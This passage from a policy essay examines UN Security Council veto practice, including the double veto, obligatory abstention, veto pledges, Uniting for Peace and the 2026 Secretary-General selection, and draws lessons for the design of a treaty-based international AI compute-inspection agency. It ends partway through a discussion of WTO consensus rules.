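The argument is weakest for investigations and condemnations, because these need no force. In May 2014 Russia and China stopped the Council from referring Syria to the International Criminal Court, although 13 members were in favour. In July 2015 Russia vetoed a draft to mark the twentieth anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide, and three weeks later it vetoed an international tribunal for the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine. In the autumn of 2017 Russia ended an ongoing investigation into who was using chemical weapons in Syria by vetoing its renewal three times in less than a month.

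Other bodies did some of what the vetoes had blocked. A Dutch court convicted three men in their absence over the downing of MH17. The General Assembly set up an office in 2016 to collect evidence of crimes in Syria, though the Assembly could not give the International Criminal Court jurisdiction there. In 2018 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, where no state has a veto, voted by a majority to let the organisation's staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia voted against the decision and remained a member.

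Much of an AI agency's work would be more like the chemical weapons inquiry than a war. For example, its inspectors might have to establish whether a company had exceeded a compute limit. Such a finding would mainly serve to tell the other members what had happened, so they could not defend a US or Chinese veto over it by saying that it was unenforceable anyway.

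## Which decisions does a veto cover, and who decides that?

Whether the United States or China could veto an inspector's finding would depend on how the agency's treaty classified it. The UN Charter raises the same problem, because the veto covers only some of the Security Council's decisions. Under Article 27, any nine members can decide "procedural matters", but decisions on "all other matters", which diplomats call substantive, also need "the concurring votes of the permanent members".

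The UN Charter does not define "procedural". It groups articles on meetings, invitations, subsidiary bodies and the Security Council's own rules under the heading "Procedure", but it makes decisions on "all other matters" subject to the veto.

Security Council practice has largely settled which decisions are procedural and which are substantive. According to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2018), members accept that a decision is procedural when it puts an item on the agenda, convenes or suspends a meeting, invites someone to speak or calls an emergency session of the General Assembly. Decisions on sanctions, military action, peacekeeping missions and recommending new members are substantive.

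The Council's 2026 votes on Iran show how much depends on whether a decision is classed as procedural or substantive. Russia and China, which maintain that the sanctions have lapsed, objected to holding meetings on Iran, but those votes were procedural, so they could not veto them. The Council voted 11 to 2 to go ahead on 12 March, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining (TASS, *Russia, China oppose holding UNSC meeting to discuss Sanctions Committee report*). The vote was the same on 9 June (United Nations, *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*) and again 11 to 2 on 27 October (the Iranian newspaper Kayhan, *نشست شورای امنیت سازمان ملل در پی ارجاع پرونده ایران از آژانس*, 2026). In September, members split the same way on a draft about the panel of experts, but it failed because it was substantive and Russia and China could veto it (The Times of Israel,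 *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026).

The Security Council adopted 18 procedural motions between 1990 and 2017, 17 of them despite a vote against by at least one permanent member. Four of the motions, one each year from 2014 to 2017, let the Council discuss human rights in North Korea despite China's opposition. But a procedural motion needs nine votes, and six of the twelve that came to a vote between 2014 and February 2020 failed, according to Security Council Report's *Procedural Vote*.

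Russia and China did better where the Council works by consensus, since any member can block a decision there without a veto. The Russian ambassador, quoted by TASS, said the two had already blocked the Council's programme of work for March and opposed the sanctions committee's report. An AI agency might exempt inspections from the veto but leave the details to a committee that works by consensus, and any member could then block those details.

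### The double veto

The governments that sponsored the Charter foresaw disputes about the line. Their joint statement of 7 June 1945 predicted that few important ones would arise. If one did, the Council would first have to settle the "preliminary question" of whether the matter was procedural, and the sponsors said that this decision needed the agreement of all the permanent members. A permanent member could therefore use its veto twice:

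1. A draft resolution has enough votes to pass, but one permanent member opposes it. The draft's supporters say that it is procedural, so no veto applies.
2. The permanent member disagrees, and the Council votes on the preliminary question.
3. The permanent member votes against calling the draft procedural. This first veto makes the draft substantive, however many members think otherwise.
4. The permanent member votes against the draft itself, and this second veto defeats it.

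The two votes can come in either order. Journalists also use "double veto" in a different sense, to mean that two permanent members vetoed the same draft. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) uses it this way.

The table shows six votes on the preliminary question. The United Nations' *Article 27*, an official study of the Council's early practice, records the first five, and a later United Nations supplement records the sixth. The Council's presidency, or chair, passes to a different member each month.

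| Date | Proposal | Votes on calling it procedural (for–against–abstaining) | Chair | Chair's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1946 | Keep Spain on the list of matters before the Council | 8–2–1 | Mexico | Substantive |
| August 1946 | Postpone a vote on admitting Albania and Mongolia | 5–4–2 | Poland | Substantive |
| September 1947 | Ask the General Assembly for recommendations on clashes at the Greek border | 8–2–1 | Soviet Union | Substantive |
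| May 1948 | Set up a sub-committee on Czechoslovakia | 8–2–1 | France | Substantive |
| September 1950 | Invite Beijing to a debate on Taiwan | 9–1–1 | United Kingdom | Procedural |
| September 1959 | Set up a sub-committee on Laos | 10–1–0 | Italy | Procedural |

### Czechoslovakia and Taiwan

After Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, Chile asked the Council to look into a complaint that the Soviet Union was behind the takeover. A draft resolution proposed a sub-committee to hear evidence. Supporters called the proposal procedural because the Charter's article on subsidiary bodies comes under the heading "Procedure". Opponents replied that the sub-committee would conduct an investigation. Both sides cited the 1945 statement, which listed the creation of subsidiary bodies as procedural but made investigations subject to the veto.

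On 24 May eight members voted to call the draft procedural, and two, including the Soviet Union, voted against. The French chair ruled that the Soviet vote had made the draft substantive. Four elected members challenged the ruling because he had relied on the sponsors' statement, which they did not think bound them. Under the Council's rule 30, a chair's ruling stands unless the Council overrules it. Six members voted to overrule the chair, two voted to uphold his ruling and three permanent members abstained. Overruling him required seven votes, so the ruling stood. The draft itself got nine votes, but the Soviet Union vetoed it.

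In 1950 the government in Taiwan still held China's seat. Beijing had complained of an American invasion of Taiwan, and Ecuador proposed inviting a representative from Beijing to the debate. On 29 September seven members voted for the invitation and three, including the United States and Taiwan's delegate, voted against it. The British chair, Gladwyn Jebb, declared the proposal adopted. Taiwan's delegate objected that the 1945 statement treated only invitations to non-members as procedural, and that China was a member.

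The Council then voted on the preliminary question. Nine members called the invitation procedural, and only Taiwan's delegate voted against. He said his vote had settled the matter, as the Soviet vote had in 1948. Jebb ruled that it had not. The delegate said that Jebb had exceeded his powers and offered to take the ruling to the International Court of Justice. Jebb treated this as a challenge and put it to the vote, but nobody voted for or against it or formally abstained, so the ruling stood.

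The same rule on challenges helped the Soviet Union in 1948 and hurt Taiwan's government in 1950. Each time, the chair's opinion stood unless seven members voted to overturn it. Jebb also had the easier case, because an invitation looks more like procedure than an inquiry does. Even the United States, which had opposed this invitation, did not vote against calling it procedural.

### Why the double veto fell out of use

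In 1959, after Laos complained of attacks backed by North Vietnam, the Security Council voted on a sub-committee that would take statements and make inquiries, much like the one the Soviet Union had blocked in 1948. The Soviet Union again voted against calling the proposal procedural, but this time the Italian chair declared it procedural anyway, and the sub-committee went to Laos.

After that, no permanent member could rely on the double veto, because it worked only if the chair cooperated. Members also had fewer categories left to argue about and began to settle most procedural questions in private before a meeting. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Eight points on 'preliminary question' or 'double veto'*, found that members had agreed, at least tacitly, on how to classify every draft resolution since 1959.

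The double veto still exists in law. When Sievers and Daws were writing, the United States was trying to restore UN sanctions on Iran. If another member had submitted a draft denying that the United States had the right to do so, and had called the draft procedural, the United States could have vetoed first that classification and then the draft. Sievers and Daws consider it firmly established that a permanent member can veto the preliminary question of whether a draft is procedural. The rulings of 1950 and 1959 suggest that this is less firmly established, since both chairs overrode a permanent member's vote on that question and their rulings stood.

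### Abstention and absence

Practice has also changed the meaning of "concurring votes". The phrase seems to require all five permanent members to vote in favour, but the Council soon began to treat a draft as adopted even if one of them abstained. The United Nations study counts 64 apparently substantive decisions of this kind between 1946 and 1954. All five permanent members endorsed the practice, but some elected members had doubts. When the Council recommended Israel for membership in 1949 with a permanent member abstaining, they objected that the Council had no power to modify the Charter.

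The International Court of Justice accepted the practice in its Namibia opinion of 1971. South Africa had argued that the Council's request for the opinion was invalid because two permanent members abstained. The Court answered that the Council had consistently treated voluntary abstention as no bar to a resolution, and that UN members generally accepted this. (A party to a dispute must sometimes abstain whether it wants to or not, under a separate rule.)

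A voluntary abstention lets a permanent member show disapproval without blocking the decision. In March 2024, the United States abstained on a resolution demanding a ceasefire in Gaza, which passed with the other 14 votes. Because ten of the fifteen members are elected, a resolution can pass with no permanent member in favour. In December 1973, the ten elected members adopted a resolution on a Middle East peace conference while four permanent members abstained and China did not take part.

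The absence of a permanent member caused a sharper dispute. In January 1950 the Soviet Union walked out of the Council to protest Taiwan's holding China's seat. It stayed away until August, and was never again absent for so long. North Korea invaded South Korea in June. With no Soviet delegate there to cast a veto, the Council recommended that UN members help defend the South. The Soviet Union called the decisions illegal because two permanent members had been absent. It counted China as the second because it did not accept Taiwan's delegate as China's representative. Other members replied that an absence had the same effect as an abstention.

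An AI treaty could avoid this uncertainty by stating that a decision fails only if the United States or China votes against it. If the treaty required both to vote in favour, either could block the agency's decisions by not attending.

### Is an inspection procedural?

Suppose an AI agency had copied Article 27, with vetoes for the United States and China, and a majority of members wanted to inspect a data centre in Texas. They could argue that the veto does not apply because an inspection only gathers facts, without finding anyone guilty or penalising anyone, and because the agency would be using its own inspectors, much as the Security Council uses a sub-committee. The United States could reply, as the sponsors argued in 1945, that an investigation may start a chain of events that ends in enforcement.

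The United States would probably have the better case. The sub-committees proposed in 1948 and 1959 were mainly meant to hear from people who wanted to talk, whereas the agency's inspectors would enter a private building on American soil and might see trade secrets. But the Council's precedents conflict, and under the Charter's wording the answer could depend on which country held the chair that month. It would be better for the treaty to classify inspections before anyone proposes one. Whether they should be subject to the veto is a separate question that depends on what the two governments regard as vital.

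### Three ways to settle it in advance

The treaty could list every decision that the veto covers and leave the rest to a majority, and this list would bind all parties from the start. The UN Charter does the reverse, putting every Security Council decision under the veto unless it is procedural. In 1949 the General Assembly recommended a list of 35 kinds of decision that the Council should treat as procedural. Four permanent members had voted for it, but the Soviet Union would not agree and the Council never debated it.

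However, new technology might raise cases that the list doesn't clearly cover. If inspectors could monitor a data centre's activity remotely through devices on its chips, members would disagree about whether that was an inspection. Some decisions would also fall into two categories. In the Spanish case of 1946, the operative part of the draft resolution would only have kept an item on the list of matters before the Security Council, but the Soviet Union objected to conclusions about Spain in the preamble. The treaty could require the agency to vote on such conclusions separately.

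A second way is to let the chair rule, subject to a majority vote of the members. This is quick and can deal with cases that nobody foresaw. But the majority could then limit what the veto covers. In an agency of 50 members, 26 could decide that an order to halt a training run was procedural, and so not subject to the veto. This means that *p*, the chance of being outvoted on something vital in the simple model of joining, would no longer be zero. A government that wanted a veto because it distrusted the majority would be unlikely to accept this.

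The third option is a court. Judges would at least have to give reasons, and a losing state might find their decision easier to accept than a vote by its rivals. But the Namibia opinion came almost eleven months after the Council requested it, and a training run could be over by then. The treaty would also have to specify whether inspectors could enter while the case was pending, and whichever side the rule favored would have a reason to delay. The two governments have also shown little trust in international judges. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it, and the People's Republic of China has never given a general acceptance. They might accept a small panel of arbitrators, half of them chosen by each side, with a few days to decide and no power except to interpret the list.

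A closed list seems the best starting point because a government can read it before deciding whether to join, while it can't know how future chairs or judges will rule.

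## Can veto-holders be stopped from protecting themselves?

Suppose an AI agency's inspectors report that an American company has trained a model above the compute limit, and that the US government knew. The members vote on whether the United States has broken the treaty. If the United States can veto the finding, it is judging its own case and can avoid being found in violation whatever the evidence. China could do the same. The other members could then enforce the treaty against everyone except the two countries whose developers matter most.

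The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already works much like this. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation, even one into its own conduct. A proposal that the permanent members give up this veto failed during the negotiations.

The first complaint came in October 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running a biological weapons programme. Only Russia and China voted for Russia's draft resolution to set up an inquiry. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and all ten elected members abstained, several of them because they said Russia had produced no credible evidence. The case shows that a great power has reason to fear false accusations, but this one failed without a veto because the draft was seven votes short of passing.

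### Obligatory abstention

The UN Charter has a rule against judging one's own case. Article 27(3), which contains the veto, also requires that "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting". This applies only to decisions under Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, and Article 52(3), on settling local disputes through regional bodies. Under Chapter VI, the Security Council can investigate and recommend but cannot compel. Sanctions and force come under Chapter VII, where the Yalta compromise let permanent members keep their veto even when they are parties to the dispute.

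Security Council Report sets out four conditions, all of which must hold before a member has to abstain:

- The decision is substantive, not procedural.
- It falls under Chapter VI or Article 52(3).
- There is a dispute.
- The member is a party to it.

Members can argue about each of these conditions. Chapter VI refers to both "disputes" and "situations", and only a dispute has parties. If the Council treats a war as a "situation", the state waging it can claim that it need not abstain. *Revitalizing the obligatory abstention rule in the UN Security Council* (Kato, 2025) counters that a situation is broad enough to exist alongside a dispute. The Charter also does not define "party", and Council members have discussed, but not settled, whether a state that arms one side should count as a party. Many draft resolutions do not mention which chapter they come under.

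Members often followed the rule at first. In February 1946 Syria and Lebanon complained that British and French troops had not left. Britain and France would not concede that there was a dispute, but they abstained. The draft resolution still failed, because the Soviet Union thought it too mild and cast the Council's first veto. Britain abstained again in 1947, on its own complaint against Albania over mines in the Corfu Channel and on Egypt's complaint about British troops. India and Pakistan each abstained on every resolution about their conflict while serving on the Council in the early 1950s.

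These cases are weaker evidence than they look. India and Pakistan had no veto to give up. Britain was the accuser in the Corfu case. It was the accused in the Egyptian case, but none of the three draft resolutions had enough support to pass.

In 1960 Argentina became the last member to cite the rule as its reason for not voting. Israeli agents had abducted Adolf Eichmann, one of the organisers of the Holocaust, from Buenos Aires, and Argentina, then an elected member, complained that this violated its sovereignty. Its delegate did not take part in the Council's vote on 23 June. Here too the abstaining member gave up very little, since Argentina was the accuser and the resolution passed easily without it. In February 1980 Britain stayed out of a vote on its own conduct and so let through a resolution telling it to carry out the peace settlement in Southern Rhodesia impartially, but it did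 not give Article 27 as the reason.

By then most members ignored the rule. The legal scholar Enrico Milano, cited by Security Council Report, counted 16 failures to abstain between 1952 and 1990. In 1986 the United States vetoed two drafts urging it to obey the International Court's judgment in favour of Nicaragua, although it could argue that the rule didn't apply because the Charter deals with court judgments in a different chapter. Elected members raised the rule now and then, but the permanent members have not done so since 1947, perhaps because each may one day want to vote on its own disputes.

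### Russia's votes on Ukraine

On 15 March 2014 Russia vetoed a draft Security Council resolution that would have declared the planned referendum in Crimea invalid. The draft urged a peaceful resolution of "this dispute", so it fell under Chapter VI. Yet no Council member said at the meeting that Russia had to abstain (Sievers and Daws 2017, *Vote on Ukraine/Crimea in context of Article 27(3)*).

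On 25 February 2022, Russia vetoed a draft Security Council resolution on its invasion of Ukraine. Norway said afterwards that Russia should have abstained "in the spirit of the Charter". Russia held the Council's presidency that month, so its ambassador chaired the vote. *Remarks by Professor Jennifer Trahan* argues that the draft also arguably came under Chapter VI of the Charter, and so was not open to a Russian veto. If Russia had abstained, the draft would have passed, though only as a recommendation.

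Peters (2023), in *The war in Ukraine and legal limitations on Russian vetoes*, goes further, arguing that the other members should treat such a veto as an abstention. She reads "dispute" broadly because the clause exists to stop a state from judging its own case. She adds that a state abuses its right to vote if it uses the veto to shield its own obvious aggression. She would let the General Assembly or the International Court decide when a veto is abusive, but accepts that governments have not acted on this reasoning. A chair could in principle declare a draft adopted over a veto, much as the British and Italian chairs overrode the double veto in 1950 and 1959. No chair has tried this over Ukraine.

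Pressure to revive the rule has grown. The Pact for the Future, which UN members adopted in September 2024, calls for adherence to Article 27(3). Nine speakers, some speaking for groups of countries, made the same demand at a Council debate in November 2025, but none of the nine had a seat on the Council. Kato concludes that members never agreed to drop the rule and that it still binds them. He may well be right about the law, but the rule has not stopped any Russian veto.

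An AI treaty could avoid many of these arguments by defining the accused party as the member on whose territory the data centre stands, or whose company ran it. Members could still use their vetoes to protect allies, as the United States does for Israel. If an American ally hosted the offending data centre, the United States could block the finding. The treaty would also have to stop the majority from suspending a member's veto just by accusing it, perhaps by requiring a report from the inspectors first.

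### Pledges not to use the veto

Permanent members can also promise not to use their vetoes in certain cases. In 2001, an international commission suggested such a promise for military interventions to protect civilians, but only where a permanent member's vital interests were not at stake. World leaders left the idea out of their 2005 summit declaration, reportedly under pressure from China, Russia and the United States.

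Two pledges from 2015 concern genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. One, proposed by France and Mexico, asks the permanent members to agree collectively not to use the veto in such cases. By May 2026 it had 118 supporters, after eleven African countries joined during a summit in Nairobi, according to Free Malaysia Today's *France says 11 more countries back limiting vetoes at UN Security Council* (2026). Its sponsors hope to reach 129, two thirds of the UN's members. France is the only permanent member that supports it.

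The other pledge is a code of conduct from the Accountability, Coherence and Transparency (ACT) group, an alliance of 27 mostly small and medium-sized states. Any country can sign, because any country may one day sit on the Security Council. Signatories promise not to vote against a "credible" draft resolution to prevent or end atrocities. Britain refused to sign until the word "credible" was included. In March 2026, Security Council Report counted 130 member states supporting the code, including Britain and France but no other permanent member.

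Neither Britain nor France has broken its promise, but they had already gone 25 years without casting a veto when they made it. The code also permits abstention, and Britain abstained in December 2023 when the United States vetoed a draft resolution for a ceasefire in Gaza. In February 2025 both countries disliked an American resolution on Ukraine that left out the country's territorial integrity. They abstained and let it pass, though neither pledge obviously required this. Something other than the pledges seems to restrain them, perhaps a worry that using the veto would draw attention to how they came to have it.

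The United States has supported neither pledge, but in September 2022 it made a looser promise to refrain from using the veto except in rare and extraordinary circumstances. Its delegate said the same in the General Assembly, according to a United Nations meeting summary. United Nations University's *The Veto Initiative* (2024, updated August 2026) lists eight vetoes that the United States cast between October 2023 and September 2025, all on matters concerning Israel and the Palestinians. American officials could say that the war in Gaza was extraordinary, and nobody else had the right under the promise to decide whether it was.

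As a partial remedy, France has considered having the Secretary-General bring mass atrocities to the Council's attention, either on his own initiative or at the request of the UN's human rights chief or fifty member states. An AI agency could give its chief inspector a similar role. If the United States and China had pledged not to veto findings against themselves, the inspector would announce when the pledge applied. They could still break the pledge, but they could no longer claim that it didn't cover the case.

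### A debate after every veto

On 26 April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the General Assembly adopted resolution 76/262 without a vote. Liechtenstein led the campaign for it. The resolution requires the Assembly's president to convene a debate within ten working days of any Security Council veto, unless an emergency session is already dealing with the matter. It also invites the Council to send the Assembly a report at least 72 hours before the debate. The state that cast the veto may speak early in the debate, but it does not have to attend or explain its veto.

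The United States, Britain and France were among the resolution's 83 sponsors. Britain and France expected to cast no vetoes, and the resolution drew attention to Russia's vetoes. The United States may also have thought it had little to lose, since the Assembly already debated Israel often.

By the end of August 2026, permanent members had used the veto 20 times since the resolution. Fourteen of those vetoes led to debates under the resolution, and emergency sessions dealt with the other six, according to United Nations University. None of the fourteen debates produced a resolution. Two more followed in the autumn, on Iran and Western Sahara.

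Security Council Report concludes that the debates have made the veto more transparent but have "not curtailed" its use. Their effect is hard to measure because the wars in Ukraine and Gaza would probably have led to many vetoes anyway, and nobody can count the vetoes that a government considered but did not cast. Governments do seem to feel some obligation to explain their vetoes. Through the end of 2025, every permanent member that cast one chose to speak at the debate that followed.

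The explanations can be thin, though. In the 1 October 2026 debate on Iran, China's deputy ambassador said his country had voted to "uphold a correct sense of right and wrong", according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). The Assembly's president said the procedure "cannot substitute" for effective action by the Council.

The debate on Western Sahara took place on 10 and 11 November, well within the time limit but after the UN mission's mandate had expired. Gaston (2026), in *Beyond the Veto*, argues that the Assembly could use its own powers to preserve some of the mission's work, such as monitoring and liaison. A debate about a veto in an AI agency could also come too late if the default outcome took effect at once. A company could finish a training run, or get much further with it, in ten working days.

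### Uniting for Peace

The General Assembly found a stronger way round the veto in November 1950, once the Soviet Union was back in the Council and could block action on the war in Korea. The Assembly's Uniting for Peace resolution provides for this kind of deadlock:

1. The Council fails to act on a threat to peace because the permanent members disagree.
2. Any nine Council members, or a majority of the Assembly, can call an emergency session of the Assembly. In the Council this is a procedural vote, so no veto applies.
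3. The Assembly can recommend collective measures, including armed force in some cases, by two thirds of the members voting.

Security Council Report counts eight times that the Council referred a matter to the Assembly and five times that the Assembly used the procedure itself. On 27 February 2022, Russia voted against referring the war in Ukraine to the Assembly but could not block the referral.

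States are free to ignore the Assembly's recommendations. The Assembly has recommended force under this procedure only once, in February 1951, when it asked members to support the UN's action in Korea. Scholars disagree about whether that recommendation added anything to what the Council had already decided.

Two crises in the autumn of 1956 show what the procedure can do. Britain and France joined Israel in attacking Egypt and vetoed calls to end the attack. The Council referred the matter to the Assembly, which called for a ceasefire and set up the first armed UN peacekeeping force. British and French troops left Egypt before the end of the year. In the same weeks the Soviet Union vetoed a draft on its invasion of Hungary, and the Assembly called on it to withdraw, but Soviet troops stayed. The outcomes differed largely because the United States refused to help Britain through a run on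 the pound until it agreed to leave Egypt. The Assembly's votes made it easier for Britain to give way, but they probably would not have been enough without American pressure.

The sessions on Ukraine have had smaller results. In November 2022 the Assembly recommended an international register of the damage Russia had caused, and six months later the Council of Europe, a regional human rights organisation, set one up in The Hague. The register could help Ukrainians claim compensation one day, but it has not changed how Russia fights the war.

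### How the restraints compare

| Restraint | Who enforces it | Cost to the veto-holder | Did behaviour change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligatory abstention | In practice nobody, though a chair could try | Loss of the veto over recommendations in its own disputes | Some early compliance, almost none since 1960 |
| Pledges of 2015 | Each signatory judges itself | Little, for states that had stopped using the veto | No visible change |
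| Resolution 76/262 | The Assembly's president | A public debate, usually with an explanation | Vetoes continue, but states defend them in public |
| Uniting for Peace | Nine Council members or a majority of the Assembly | Condemnation, plus any pressure that other states choose to apply | Yes over Egypt, with American pressure, but not over Hungary or Ukraine |

The General Assembly can hold a debate or an emergency session without the veto-holder's cooperation, but the vetoed draft still fails. Obligatory abstention would prevent the veto, which is why the permanent members have had no interest in reviving the practice. An AI treaty could do better by instructing the agency's staff not to count the accused member's vote, as the League of Nations did with Japan's vote in 1933, so that nobody would have to persuade the accused government to abstain.

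### Would the exception defeat the purpose of the veto?

An American or Chinese negotiator would probably reply that a veto that doesn't apply when its holder is accused is not the guarantee their government wanted. In the simple model of joining, the exception would raise *p*, the chance of being outvoted, above zero again in the very cases where the loss *L* may be greatest.

This is a good objection to removing the veto over penalties. The Soviet Union refused any such limit in 1945. The 1946 American plan for an atomic agency, which would have banned vetoes over punishment, went much further than the Charter does. But the Soviet Union accepted the abstention clause, and an AI treaty could similarly deny an accused government a vote on whether it had broken the rules, while still letting it veto a penalty or an order to halt.

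The exception would also increase *B*, the benefit of membership, because neither country could block a finding that it had cheated. A government that worried more about its rival's secret training runs than about false accusations might prefer a treaty with the exception. It would have to trust the inspectors and would want to know how many of the other members usually side with its rival.

A finding can hurt the accused country even if it carries no penalty. Other countries might cite it when they cut off chip supplies, and the accused government could not veto their decisions. The treaty could also free the other members from their own compute limits as soon as the agency found a serious violation, without a second vote. A country would then gain less by cheating, but its government would have more reason to demand a veto over the finding itself.

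## What happens when a veto covers appointments?

Even if an AI treaty barred the United States from voting on an inspector's finding against it, the US government could protect itself with a veto over the choice of chief inspector. It could hold out for someone it expected to be lenient, or block every candidate until the post fell vacant and nobody could make findings. In the UN, permanent members have used their veto over appointments to remove Secretaries-General they disliked. In the World Trade Organization, where every member can block appointments, the United States has left the appeal court without judges.

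### How the Security Council chooses a Secretary-General

Under Article 97 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General "upon the recommendation of the Security Council". A recommendation needs nine votes in the Council, and any permanent member can veto it. In 1946 the Assembly asked the Council to send it only one name, so the Assembly normally just confirms the Council's choice. The Charter has no rule for what happens if the Council cannot agree on anyone.

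The Council now narrows the field with straw polls before it votes formally. Each of the 15 members marks every candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". All the ballots look the same in the early rounds. In later rounds the permanent members use red ballots, which reveal that a candidate faces a veto but not which government would cast it. A red "discourage" has no legal force, and the government that marked it can change its mind. But it can end a candidacy without a formal veto, and so without the General Assembly debate that follows one.

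### Lie, Waldheim and Boutros-Ghali

Trygve Lie of Norway, the first Secretary-General, supported the UN's defence of South Korea in 1950. That October the Soviet Union vetoed a second term for him, and the United States made clear it would veto anyone else. The Assembly then extended Lie's term by three years, by 46 votes to 5, without a recommendation from the Council. Supporters argued that an extension was not a new appointment, so Article 97 did not apply. The Soviet Union called the vote illegal and refused to deal with Lie, who announced his resignation in November 1952.

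The Assembly had got round the veto, but Lie could do little to mediate between the great powers when one of them ignored him. The director of an AI agency might be even worse off, because inspectors would need the host government's cooperation for every visit to a data centre.

In 1981 Kurt Waldheim of Austria sought a third term as UN Secretary-General. China, which wanted someone from a developing country, vetoed him sixteen times. The United States kept vetoing his main rival, Salim Ahmed Salim of Tanzania. After about six weeks Olara Otunnu, the Ugandan ambassador who chaired the Security Council that December, persuaded both men to step aside and used straw polls to find out whom the permanent members would accept. The Council settled on Javier Pérez de Cuéllar of Peru.

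In November 1996, 14 of the 15 Security Council members voted to give Boutros Boutros-Ghali of Egypt a second term as UN Secretary-General, and the United States vetoed it. He had quarrelled with Washington over Bosnia. That spring he had also published a report finding that Israel's shelling of a UN compound at Qana, in Lebanon, was unlikely to have been a mistake. American officials complained mainly that he was too slow to reform the UN. France then opposed Kofi Annan of Ghana, the American favourite, for several rounds of voting before giving way.

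A permanent member can reject a candidate but cannot impose one, since the other four have vetoes too. China removed Waldheim but did not get Salim appointed, though it had supported him. The United States got the candidate it wanted in 1996, but only after France stopped objecting.

### The 2026 selection

António Guterres finishes his second term as UN secretary-general on 31 December 2026. By 4 December the Security Council had held ten straw polls without finding a successor, according to Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears*. The first was on 30 July, and the ten rounds equal the record from 1996, according to Infokava's *UN Security Council fails for 10th time to pick Guterres successor*.

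The permanent members first used red ballots on 16 October. Africanews' *All seven candidates to lead UN receive Security Council veto* (2026) reported that each of the seven candidates at the time got at least one red "discourage". The three leading candidates each got two, according to KSAT's *Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support* (2026). One of the seven, the former Senegalese president Macky Sall, has since withdrawn, and two new candidates have joined. After the ninth poll on 20 November, Massoud's *UN Security Council's ninth straw poll brings no resolution* (2026) reported that Mike Waltz, the American ambassador, had told candidates without enough support to "step aside".

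Eight candidates remained at the tenth poll on 30 November. The Council does not publish the results, but diplomats leaked them. The table shows the top four.

| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | "Discourage" votes from permanent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan (Costa Rica), head of the UN's trade and development body | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh (United Arab Emirates), diplomat | 8 | 5 | 1 |
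| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett (Guyana), ambassador to the UN | 8 | 5 or 7 | 2 or 3 |
| Rafael Grossi (Argentina), head of the IAEA | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Accounts of the votes against Rodrigues Birkett differ. Otunnu, who introduced the straw polls in 1981, is a candidate this time and trails well behind.

Grynspan has enough votes to win if no permanent member vetoes her. Observers presume the vetoes would come from the United States and Russia, according to UA.News' *The UN Security Council Has Not Agreed on a Successor to Guterres* (2026). Nusseibeh entered late, and the number of permanent members against her fell from three to one in ten days. Wagenheim (2026), in *UN secretary-general race still undecided after 10 straw polls*, writes that she would win if that one member changed its mind. It would have to switch to "encourage", because a switch to "no opinion" would leave her with eight votes,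 one short of the nine she needs.

Waltz has said that the Council may have to consider "some type of caretaker or interim options". Some diplomats expect that one of Guterres's deputies would run the UN while the search continued. When Dag Hammarskjöld died in office in 1961, the Soviet Union wanted three people to lead the UN together, but the Assembly eventually appointed U Thant of Burma as acting Secretary-General for the rest of the term. However, no rule determines who takes over if the Council fails to choose anyone by the end of the year. Five of the ten elected members will leave the Council on 1 January, so a candidate could lose supporters even if every permanent member kept the same position.

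A vacancy would hurt some permanent members more than others. American officials have said that none of the candidates is ideal, and the Trump administration has cut UN funding and wants the organisation to do less. A weak caretaker might suit the administration reasonably well, so governments that would mind the vacancy more have to make the concessions.

### Do candidates avoid offending the permanent five?

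Boutros-Ghali's defeat gave later Secretaries-General a reason to be cautious in their first term. Annan called the invasion of Iraq illegal in 2004, and Guterres condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Both were in their second term and, by custom, could not expect a third. One of the 2026 candidates, Ivonne Baki of Ecuador, has proposed a single five-year term so that the Secretary-General could make difficult decisions without worrying about re-election.

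But the pattern is far from consistent. Lie backed the defence of South Korea a few months before his term came up for renewal, and Boutros-Ghali offended Washington in his first term. The wars in Iraq and Ukraine also happened to start during Annan's and Guterres's second terms, and both men might have said the same things earlier if the wars had started earlier.

The veto's effect on people who want the job is harder to judge. Human rights groups have criticised Grynspan for staying silent when Costa Rica refused entry to Francesca Albanese, a UN investigator on Palestinian rights whom the United States sanctioned in 2025. Grynspan may have wanted to avoid offending Washington, or she may equally have been reluctant to criticise the government that nominated her. The selection process probably also favours people who were cautious long before they became candidates, and nobody can see which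 outspoken people decided not to run.

Grossi's candidacy is closer to the problem an AI agency would face. He has campaigned while running an agency whose inspectors report on Iran's nuclear programme, which bitterly divides the permanent members. An inspector who hopes for promotion has a reason to please the governments that can veto it. No public evidence shows that Grossi changed a report for this reason, and three permanent members opposed him anyway.

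The evidence that the veto changes what Secretaries-General do is suggestive at best, but there is much stronger evidence that it can end their careers, and an AI agency's director would know that.

### The WTO's two consensus rules

A dispute over the WTO's trade rules first goes to a panel. Murrill explains in *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body* that either side can then appeal to the Appellate Body, which can uphold, modify or reverse the panel's legal conclusions. A ruling takes effect when the WTO's members, meeting as the Dispute Settlement Body, adopt it.

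WTO members adopt rulings by negative consensus, which means a ruling is adopted unless every member opposes it. Adoption is almost automatic because the country that won is unlikely to oppose the ruling. Before the WTO opened in 1995, its predecessor required positive consensus, so the losing country could block a ruling. The United States was among the countries that wanted to end this, because other governments had blocked rulings in its favour.

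Negative consensus also applies to setting up a panel, but only after a first request has been refused. On 24 November 2026 the United States objected to Brazil's request for a panel on new American tariffs, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). If Brazil asks again at a later meeting, the United States will not be able to block the panel.

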